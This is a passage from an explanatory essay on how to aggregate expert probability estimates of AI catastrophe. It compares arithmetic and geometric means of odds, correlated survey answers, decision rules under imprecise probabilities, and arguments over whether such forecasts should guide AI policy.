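About half of the simulated totals were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow's headline figure was the geometric mean of odds across all the totals, which was 1.6%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%, so the choice of mean determined whether the result fell below the Future Fund's 3%. The headline figure also depended heavily on a few respondents. When Froolow removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

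### Pooling before or after multiplying

Much of the debate about the 1.6% concerned which mean to use. An analyst also has to decide whether to pool people's answers to each step or their overall probabilities, and whether to treat the steps as independent.

Suppose one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying the steps gives 81% for the first person and 1% for the second. Picking each step's answer at random from either person, as Froolow did, adds two more combinations, each of which gives 9%.

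| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 25% | 25% |
| Mix the answers at random, multiply, then pool | 25% | 13% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then pool | 41% | 17% |

With the arithmetic mean, the difference between 25% and 41% comes from what we learn when the first step happens. On the mixture reading with equal weights, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the person who gave it 90% is nine times as likely to be right as the other, so the second step then has an 82% chance, and the chance of both is 50% × 82% = 41%. We get 25% if we assume that the first step is no evidence about whom to trust on the second.

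One person who considers two theories equally likely can make the same mistake. If both steps have a 90% chance under one theory and a 10% chance under the other, the person should give the second step 82% once the first has happened. Someone who gives it 50% has failed to imagine the first step coming true, which is the first of the biases Carlsmith described.

The same three methods give these totals for Froolow's survey:

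| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Mix the answers at random, multiply, then pool | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The geometric mean of odds produces both the highest and the lowest figure in the table because it usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean. The average answer to a typical step was about 68%, so pooling the answers to each step this way raised the step probabilities, and multiplying them gave 18.7%. Most of the totals were far below 50%, so pooling them this way lowered the result.

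Mixing the answers at random barely changes the arithmetic mean, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The gap between 9.74% and 9.65% is about what chance would produce in 5,000 draws, so Froolow didn't need a simulation to get the mean.

Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean to 17.3%, which shows that people who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to others. Froolow acknowledged that assuming independence was the essay's biggest limitation, but thought the correlations were too weak to overturn the result. In this survey, the choice of mean does matter more than the correlations, since it changes the simulated result sixfold, while keeping people's answers together less than doubles either mean.

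Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for every premise. If we add Carlsmith's own answers, taking the arithmetic mean for each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%, while taking the arithmetic mean of the ten totals gives 10.6%. The geometric mean of odds of the totals is only 1.5%, mostly because one reviewer's answers multiply to about 1 in 5 million. Without this reviewer, the geometric mean of odds is 5.1% and the arithmetic mean of the totals is 11.8%.

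When every respondent answers every step, it makes sense to keep each person's answers together. Mixing answers from different people creates combinations that nobody believes, such as one person's confidence that AI will seek power with another's confidence that humans will easily stop it. Mixing is more reasonable when different specialists answer different steps, since someone who is right about computer chips isn't much more likely to be right about international politics. It could also help if each person's answers were correlated across steps only because some people habitually choose high or low numbers, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether that is the reason.

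### One probability or many possible worlds

Several readers objected that the probability of catastrophe could not be 1.6% even if the simulation was right, because 7.6% of the simulated totals were above 35%. A 7.6% chance of living in a world with a risk above 35% adds at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall risk by itself.

To evaluate a bet on a single event, you need only the arithmetic mean of your distribution over its probability. Suppose you think the probability is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and someone offers you a bet that pays $80 if the event happens and costs you $20 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would get a probability of 9%, calculate an expected loss of $11, and refuse a good bet.

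Froolow replied that any single figure leaves out the most useful result, how many of the possible worlds have a low risk. For example, a house might seem to have a 10% risk of fire each year until a builder explains that one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% risk, and the others have a 1% risk. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, because a 50% house should be rewired or sold, while the owner of a 1% house can do very little. Froolow looked for similar information about AI by checking which steps best separated simulated totals below 3% from those above 35%. One was whether power-seeking AI systems would gain enough power to disempower humanity, so Froolow suggested that funders study how to contain such systems.

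The reply is right about the house, but the survey doesn't show that AI risk divides in the same way. Suppose a quarter of respondents say there is almost no chance that AI systems with safe goals will be hard to build, and the rest are almost certain they will be. The difficulty might be a fact of nature that nobody can change, or it might depend on whether only a few careful companies can build AGI, which a government could influence. The survey answers would be the same either way, but the argument for acting would be very different.

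A respondent's single number can also hide this information. Two people may say 50%, one because they expect something like a coin toss to decide the outcome, and the other because they think the risk is either 1% or 99%, depending on a fact that researchers could discover. To find out where action or research would help, survey designers would have to ask respondents what each probability depends on.

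### The 2023 prize

The argument resumed when *'Dissolving' AI Risk* won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists Alex Bates as the author and notes that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning essays.

In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Ted Sanders, another entrant, questioned the comparison with the Fermi paradox. If there is a 50% chance of 10 billion alien civilizations and a 50% chance of none, the expected number is 5 billion, yet seeing none would not be surprising. But for a catastrophe that can happen only once, the expected number of occurrences equals its probability, so this way of resolving the paradox doesn't apply.

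Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean, which he gave as 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, citing its record on other forecasts, and considered the independence assumption the main error. He would have multiplied each person's answers together and then taken the geometric mean of odds of those products. Sanders came to agree that independence was the bigger problem. For this survey, Sevilla's method gives 2.3%, still below the Future Fund's 3%. Correcting both alleged errors gives 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%.

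*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, another winning essay, by Freitas-Groff, compares AGI with past events instead of multiplying steps, and it reports both kinds of mean. For the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent species appears, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the weighted geometric mean is 0.524%. Reporting only one would have hidden this thirteenfold difference. Some of the averages need checking, however. The essay gives an arithmetic mean of 30.5% for AI's forecast share of the economy, although the lowest value is 34.3%.

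### Models built on expert estimates

Researchers have since begun to build models that carry each expert's uncertainty through the whole calculation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing a route to harm into measurable steps and estimating how likely each is to succeed with and without help from a language model. According to the paper, early models will probably depend heavily on expert judgment, as some estimates of nuclear power risks do, because many AI risks have no precedent.

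*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks experts for a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity at several levels of AI capability. To reduce overconfidence, it uses the IDEA protocol, the procedure from the earlier study of natural resource estimates.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it causes. The researchers turned each expert's best guesses and intervals into distributions, drew thousands of random values from them to simulate that expert's total, and then mixed the experts' results. Each simulated total therefore uses only one expert's answers, and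 if the experts are weighted equally, the mean of the mixture is the arithmetic mean of their individual means.

The order matters here too. Suppose two experts answer as follows:

| Quantity | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $1 million | $1 billion |

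The average of the two totals is about $500 million, but averaging each row first and then multiplying gives about $166 million. Unlike probabilities, the number of attackers and the damage per attack have no fixed upper limit, so a high answer can more than offset a low one. A few very high estimates can determine the mean in a model like this, whereas in Froolow's simulation low answers pulled most of the totals down.

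Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and that disagreement grew as the AI capabilities became more advanced. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To cover all nine, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. The simulated estimates of total risk were lower than the humans' and less uncertain, especially for advanced AI, so replacing people with language models could make a range look narrower without any new evidence. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and present the risk models mainly as a way to compare risks and find where experts disagree.

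Models of AI catastrophe are less developed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, finds few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophe scenarios, and notes that researchers usually describe several scenarios instead of calculating with their uncertainty. The paper also discusses fault trees, which engineers use to combine events that must all happen for a failure to occur with events that can each cause it alone. A fault tree could include both Carlsmith's chain and routes to catastrophe that bypass some of its premises. The experts would still have to agree on which routes to include and, as with the climate tipping points, how they affect each other.

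## Which summary suits which policy decision

Nobody can check whether 13.2%, 5% or 3.5% is closest to the true probability of AI catastrophe, because no record of that probability exists. We can still call a summary biased if we first say what it should estimate. Suppose someone thinks several probabilities are equally likely to be right. We can work out their best decision from all of those probabilities, then check whether a single number leads to the same decision. The number is biased upward if it overstates the risk for that decision, and downward if it understates it. Decisions depend on the probability in different ways, so the same summary can be too high for one and too low for another.

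### Expected losses and gains

Most cost-benefit analyses use expected loss, which is proportional to the probability of catastrophe. On the mixture reading, averaging the expected losses therefore gives the same answer as calculating the loss from the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, so the arithmetic mean is unbiased for this purpose. The geometric mean of odds is too low whenever the reported probabilities differ and are all below 50%.

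The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this with a choice between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble with a prize of 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying out, and another gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, which makes it worth about 5. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the gamble has an equal chance of being worth 50 or 0.5. That averages about 25, so the gamble is better than the certain gain.

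Ord then lowers the second estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.001%. At that probability, even a prize of 500,000 would be worth only about 5, so you would still choose the certain 10 over a gamble that one of two equally credible experts values at 50,000.

Defenders of the geometric mean reply that the mixture reading suits experts who reason from rival assumptions, but not experts who have already weighed each other's arguments. When experts have done that, their estimates are evidence about the same answer, and if that evidence supports 1%, the expected loss should use 1%. Both sides agree on how to calculate a loss from a probability, so their dispute is about which probability to believe. AI experts seem closer to the group that reasons from rival assumptions. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two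 groups remained far apart after debating each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that many disagreements came from fundamental differences in worldview.

### Lifespans and annual risks

In Ord's other example, one expert puts an institution's chance of failing each year at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and the decision depends on how long the institution will last. If the annual risk is constant, the expected lifespan is 1 divided by the risk.

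| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risks | 5.05% | About 20 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04% | About 100 years |
| Average of each expert's lifespan | Equivalent to 0.198% | 505 years |

The experts' figures imply lifespans of 10 and 1,000 years, so on the mixture reading the expected lifespan is 505 years. Using the arithmetic mean of the risks gives a figure about 25 times too low, because it keeps the risk at 5.05% every year. In the mixture, the risk falls over time because each year of survival makes the optimistic expert more likely to be right. After ten years without a failure, the chance that the pessimistic expert is right has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the risk for the following year is 2.7%.

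The general method is to calculate the quantity that matters for each report, then average the results. For an expected loss, this gives the same answer as using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, and for a lifespan, the same answer as using their harmonic mean, which is the 0.198% in the table. The geometric mean of odds would be right for a payoff proportional to the log-odds, but few policies have such a payoff.

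The length of the period matters even when the decision depends only on a probability. Over ten years, the two experts' annual risks compound to a 65% and a 1% chance of failure, which average to 33%. If we instead average the annual risks first and apply the result, 5.05%, to each of the ten years, we get 40%. On the mixture reading, 33% is correct. The geometric mean of odds also depends on the order. We get a ten-year risk of 12% if we pool the ten-year risks and 10% if we pool the annual ones.

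Surveys on AI usually ask about the risk by a date such as 2100, while a regulator may need an annual figure. Suppose two experts put the risk over the next 75 years at 1% and 50%, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. The average of their annual risks is 0.47%, which is the right figure for the coming year. But applying it to all 75 years gives a total of 30%, which is higher than the 25.5% average of the experts' 75-year estimates.

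### When a high number dominates the average

Ord also imagines two surveyors who inspect a rented house. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and the other gives it one in ten trillion. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 25%, and Ord would not stay in the house. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 3 million.

A critic answered that neither surveyor is believable. Hardly any rental house has a 50% chance of collapsing in one night, so the 25% comes entirely from a report that must be a mistake. The geometric mean is closer to the risk for a real house, but only because the second surveyor made a huge error in the opposite direction. If the second surveyor had said 1%, the geometric mean of odds would be 9%, which is also absurd. It is better to look up how often houses collapse and give the first surveyor almost no weight.

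There are no such records for AI catastrophe, but an analyst can show how much a doubtful report changes the mean. In the panel of five from the first section, the reports were 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and their mean was 13.2%. If the person who said 50% is half as likely to be right as each of the others, the mean falls to 9.1%. Without that person, it is 4.0%.

High values can also come from ignorance. Suppose someone knows nothing about a hazard and gives equal weight to each tenfold range between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 0.43%, or 1 in 230. If the person had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, the mean would be 4.3%. Nobody could defend either stopping point, yet the choice between them changes the expected loss tenfold. The arithmetic mean is unbiased only relative to the weights, so it can't correct weights that have no basis.

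### Rules that keep the range

Some decision rules need no weights for the individual probabilities. In the first section's example, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose the precaution that removes the whole risk costs 40 units (4% of that loss) instead of 50. It is then worthwhile under the panel's arithmetic mean and median, but not under the geometric mean of odds, which gives an expected loss of 35.

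If we treat the panel as a range from 0.1% to 50%, the expected loss without the precaution is anywhere from 1 to 500. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes rules that select a single option, such as the first four in this table, from rules that may leave several, such as the last two.

| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected utility | A cost of 40 with a loss of 500 | Buy |
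| Best-case expected utility | A cost of 40 with a loss of 1 | Don't buy |
| Hurwicz | A cost of 40 with a weighted average of 1 and 500 | Depends on the weight |
| Minimax regret | The largest regret from each choice, 39 and 460 | Buy |
| E-admissibility | Keeps each option that is best for some probability in the range | Either |
| Maximality | Drops an option only if another is better for every probability in the range | Either |

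The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the two ends of the range, as the model in the COVID-19 study did, with weight α on the pessimistic end. With this range, it favors the precaution if 500α + (1 − α) is more than 40, which requires an α above about 7.8%. The rule therefore still favors the precaution when the optimistic end gets 90% of the weight.

Giving some weight to both ends of a range avoids some strange results of the worst-case rule. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) compares two options, one with an expected utility between 4.8 and 6 and the other between 4.7 and 950. The worst-case rule picks the first because its lower end is 0.1 higher. The Hurwicz rule picks the second unless α, the weight on the lower end, is above about 99.99%.

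Minimax regret chooses the option that could fall short of the best choice by the least. If the right probability is 0.1%, buying the precaution costs 39 more than going without. If it is 50%, going without costs 460 more than buying, so the rule favors buying. In a choice like this one, the rule always gives the same answer as the midpoint of the range. This is a better reason to use the midpoint than assuming it is somebody's best guess.

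The rules differ greatly in how much they would pay for the precaution:

| Rule or summary | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Best-case expected utility | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 35 |
| Median | 50 |
| Arithmetic mean | 132 |
| Minimax regret, or the midpoint of the range | 250 |
| Worst-case expected utility | 500 |

If the five reports are equally likely to be right, the correct price is 132. The geometric mean of odds gives just over a quarter of that, and the worst-case rule gives almost four times as much. The rules that use the range also don't protect against an unreliable report, because they depend only on the lowest and highest reports. If the most pessimistic member's estimate rose from 50% to 90%, the arithmetic mean's price would rise from 132 to 212, and the worst-case price would rise from 500 to 900.

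The worst-case rule favors this precaution because the precaution is certain to work. Suppose instead that everyone puts the risk at 10% without a new regulation and between 5% and 12% with it. The risk could rise because the regulation might drive development to less careful companies. Even if the regulation cost nothing, the worst-case rule would reject it, since the expected loss could rise from 100 to 120. Minimax regret would accept it, because the regulation could lower the expected loss by 50 but raise it by only 20.

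E-admissibility and maximality leave the choice open because 4% lies inside the range. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows that these two rules always agree when there are only two options. They can disagree when there are more. For example, a third option might be a half measure that costs 22 and removes half the risk. It is never the best option, since the full precaution is better when the probability is above 3.6% and doing nothing is better when it is below 4.4%. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, but maximality allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole range. But tossing a coin to choose between the full precaution and doing nothing would cost 20 on average and also halve the risk, which is better than the half measure whatever the probability. Troffaes uses a similar argument to suggest that maximality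 permits too much.

Both rules leave fewer options as the range narrows, so new evidence can settle a decision. The worst-case rule usually picks one option even when nothing is known about the probability. With a range of 0–100%, it would justify paying up to 1,000 for the precaution, which is the entire possible loss.

Maximality can permit either of two choices even when they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a small improvement breaks a tie between equally good options but may not settle a choice between incomparable ones. If the precaution's price fell from 40 to 39, maximality would still permit either choice.

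### Comparing a range with a limit

A regulator may set a maximum acceptable probability instead of weighing costs against benefits. As the first section showed, two summaries of the same reports can fall on opposite sides of a 4% limit, so the regulator also has to specify which summary the limit applies to. One pessimist can block a project if every report has to be below the limit, and one optimist can get it approved if a single report below the limit is enough.

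The regulator could instead require a level of confidence, such as 90% confidence that the risk is below 4%. On the mixture reading with equal weights, the panel provides only 40% confidence, because two of its five reports are below 4%. This test reflects disagreement that an average would hide, but it treats reports of 5% and 50% alike. It is therefore better suited to judging whether developers have shown that a system is safe than to deciding how much to spend on safety. The limit also needs a time period, since a 4% annual risk compounds to 34% over ten years.

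### Must a rational person have an exact credence?

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people never have a range of credences, because there is no acceptable rule for acting on one. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 10–80%, you care only about money, and you know someone will offer you these two bets, one right after the other.

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected value across your range |
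|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |

If you accept both bets, you gain $5 whatever the weather. Anyone with an exact credence accepts at least one, because A has a positive expected value for credences below 60% and B for credences above 40%. But maximality lets you reject A and then B, so you can end up with nothing, which Elga considers irrational.

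A government could make the same mistake by rejecting a safety program that helps only if AI is dangerous, and later rejecting an investment that pays off only if AI is safe, even though doing both would have produced a gain either way.

Elga also considers rules that would prevent this. Under the midpoint rule, you bet as if your credence were 45%, so a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45. But it is odd that evidence too thin to support an exact credence should support an exact price. Another proposal is that rejecting A narrows your credence to 60–80%, so that you then accept B. Elga objects that your choice is not evidence about the weather. Under a third proposal, you may reject B unless you have already rejected A. But B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not you rejected A, and you care only about money.

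Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument fails against one rule, the worst-case rule. Someone who follows this rule can predict their own later choices. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because it raises their worst case from −$5 to a certain gain of $5. If they reject A, they will also reject B, because B alone has a worst case of −$7.50. They therefore accept A, since accepting it leads to $5 and rejecting it leads to nothing.

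However, someone who follows the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid information. In the earlier example of dilation, seeing how a friend's marked coin landed turned a credence of 50% in heads into a range of 10–90%. Suppose a bet on that coin pays $11 for heads and loses $10 for tails. Before seeing the marked coin, you value the bet at 50 cents and accept it. Afterward, its worst-case value is −$7.90 and you would refuse it, so you would pay up to 50 cents not to look.

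Other philosophers defend the permissive rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think rejecting both bets can be reasonable. They add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. The encyclopedia also says that the lack of a good decision rule would not show that people's beliefs are exact. For policy, the two bets give a better reason to judge related measures together than to invent an exact probability.

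### Indeterminate beliefs and paralysis

A more practical problem is that permissive rules may permit almost anything. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this happens when people use maximality and care about all the indirect effects of their actions. A forum *Summary* of the paper gives the example of two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation seems clearly better than Make-A-Wish, since it saves a child's life for about $5,000, while Make-A-Wish grants an ill child's wish for about $7,500. But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and technology far into the future, and these effects could be good or bad and much larger than the direct benefit. If someone's credal set is wide enough, some probabilities in it favor one charity and some favor the other, so maximality permits donating to either.

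A pause in AI development raises the same difficulty, because it could give safety researchers more time or let less careful developers catch up. If a pause lowers the risk under some probability distributions in a credal set and raises it under others, maximality permits both pausing and continuing. Evidence that slightly favors a pause may not change this, just as a small discount on the precaution didn't.

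The researchers Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton defend indeterminate beliefs despite this. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that people can't conceive of many relevant futures, and concludes that impartial altruists can't say which strategy has better consequences overall. The forum post *Cluelessness* stresses that this doesn't mean nothing matters. If impartial concern for all consequences gives no answer, people can still decide on other grounds, such as duties to those alive now.

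*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality depends on where someone draws the edge of the credal set. Plausible probabilities shade gradually into implausible ones, so the edge is partly arbitrary. In the precaution example, moving the bottom of the range from 3.9% to 4.1% would turn an optional purchase into a required one.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that people who give exact probabilities for hard geopolitical questions have done better than chance, so he thinks similar guesses about which actions are better should also have some value. Defenders of ranges answer that a range is not a random guess, and that success with near-term politics may not carry over to the distant future. The debate is still open. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, offering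 $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry.

Paralysis threatens ordinary policy less than it threatens a plan for improving the whole future. A government can give priority to its present citizens, and in many of its choices the same option is best at every probability in the range. If the precaution cost 0.5 units instead of 40, it would be worth buying even at the panel's lowest reported probability of 0.1%, so maximality would require buying it.

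### Should these estimates inform policy at all?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects every summary discussed so far as a basis for public policy, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting as research or for private decisions. Their main argument is that, to be legitimate, governments have to justify restrictions to those who would lose from them, such as companies hurt by limits on openly released AI models. Insurers can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable data or theory behind them, and that pooling the forecasts doesn't help if the forecasters share the same biases.

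Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about using such numbers in cost-benefit analysis. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so it matters whether the right figure is 1% or 0.01%. Officials may not notice the difference. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own 15% estimate techno-optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

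Their alternative is to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

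Requiring a policy to help even if the risk is negligible is also a way of choosing a number, because it gives all the weight to the bottom of the range. At 0.1%, the precaution that costs 40 prevents an expected loss of 1, so it would pass only if its other benefits were worth at least 39. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the requirement by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than a finding about the risk, and it is more persuasive against a ban on open models than against public spending on safety research, which restricts freedom much less.

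Defenders of forecasting add that "negligible" is itself a vague estimate. They also value how forecasts change with events. Metaculus put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, about two weeks before the invasion, while press commentary was divided. That question was settled within weeks, but a rising forecast of AI catastrophe would have no such test.

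A break-even calculation requires less precision from forecasters. An analyst can work out that the precaution is worth buying if the risk is above 4%, publish that figure, and ask experts only whether they put the risk above or below it. Three of the five panelists put it above. The public would find their reasons easier to examine than a pooled estimate of 13.2%, although one of the three said 5%, which is too close to the threshold to settle much.

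Another reader of the essay pointed out that P(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, whichever average is used. If everyone expected governments to deflect any dangerous asteroid, forecasters would put the chance of an impact near zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection program. Similarly, the panel's 13.2% measures the benefit of the precaution only if the panelists assumed that nobody would take it. The reader thought it was unclear what the risk from AI would be without safety work, since companies also have a commercial reason to make their systems controllable.

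Survey designers could make their results more useful to policymakers by asking experts to estimate the risk with and without a specific policy. Suppose one expert says the policy would lower the risk from 1% to 0.4%, and another says from 50% to 49%. Their estimates of the initial risk differ fifty-fold, but their estimates of the reduction are 0.6 and 1 percentage points. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units, the policy would be worth 6 units by the first expert's estimates and 10 by the second's. The arithmetic and geometric means of those values are both about 8.
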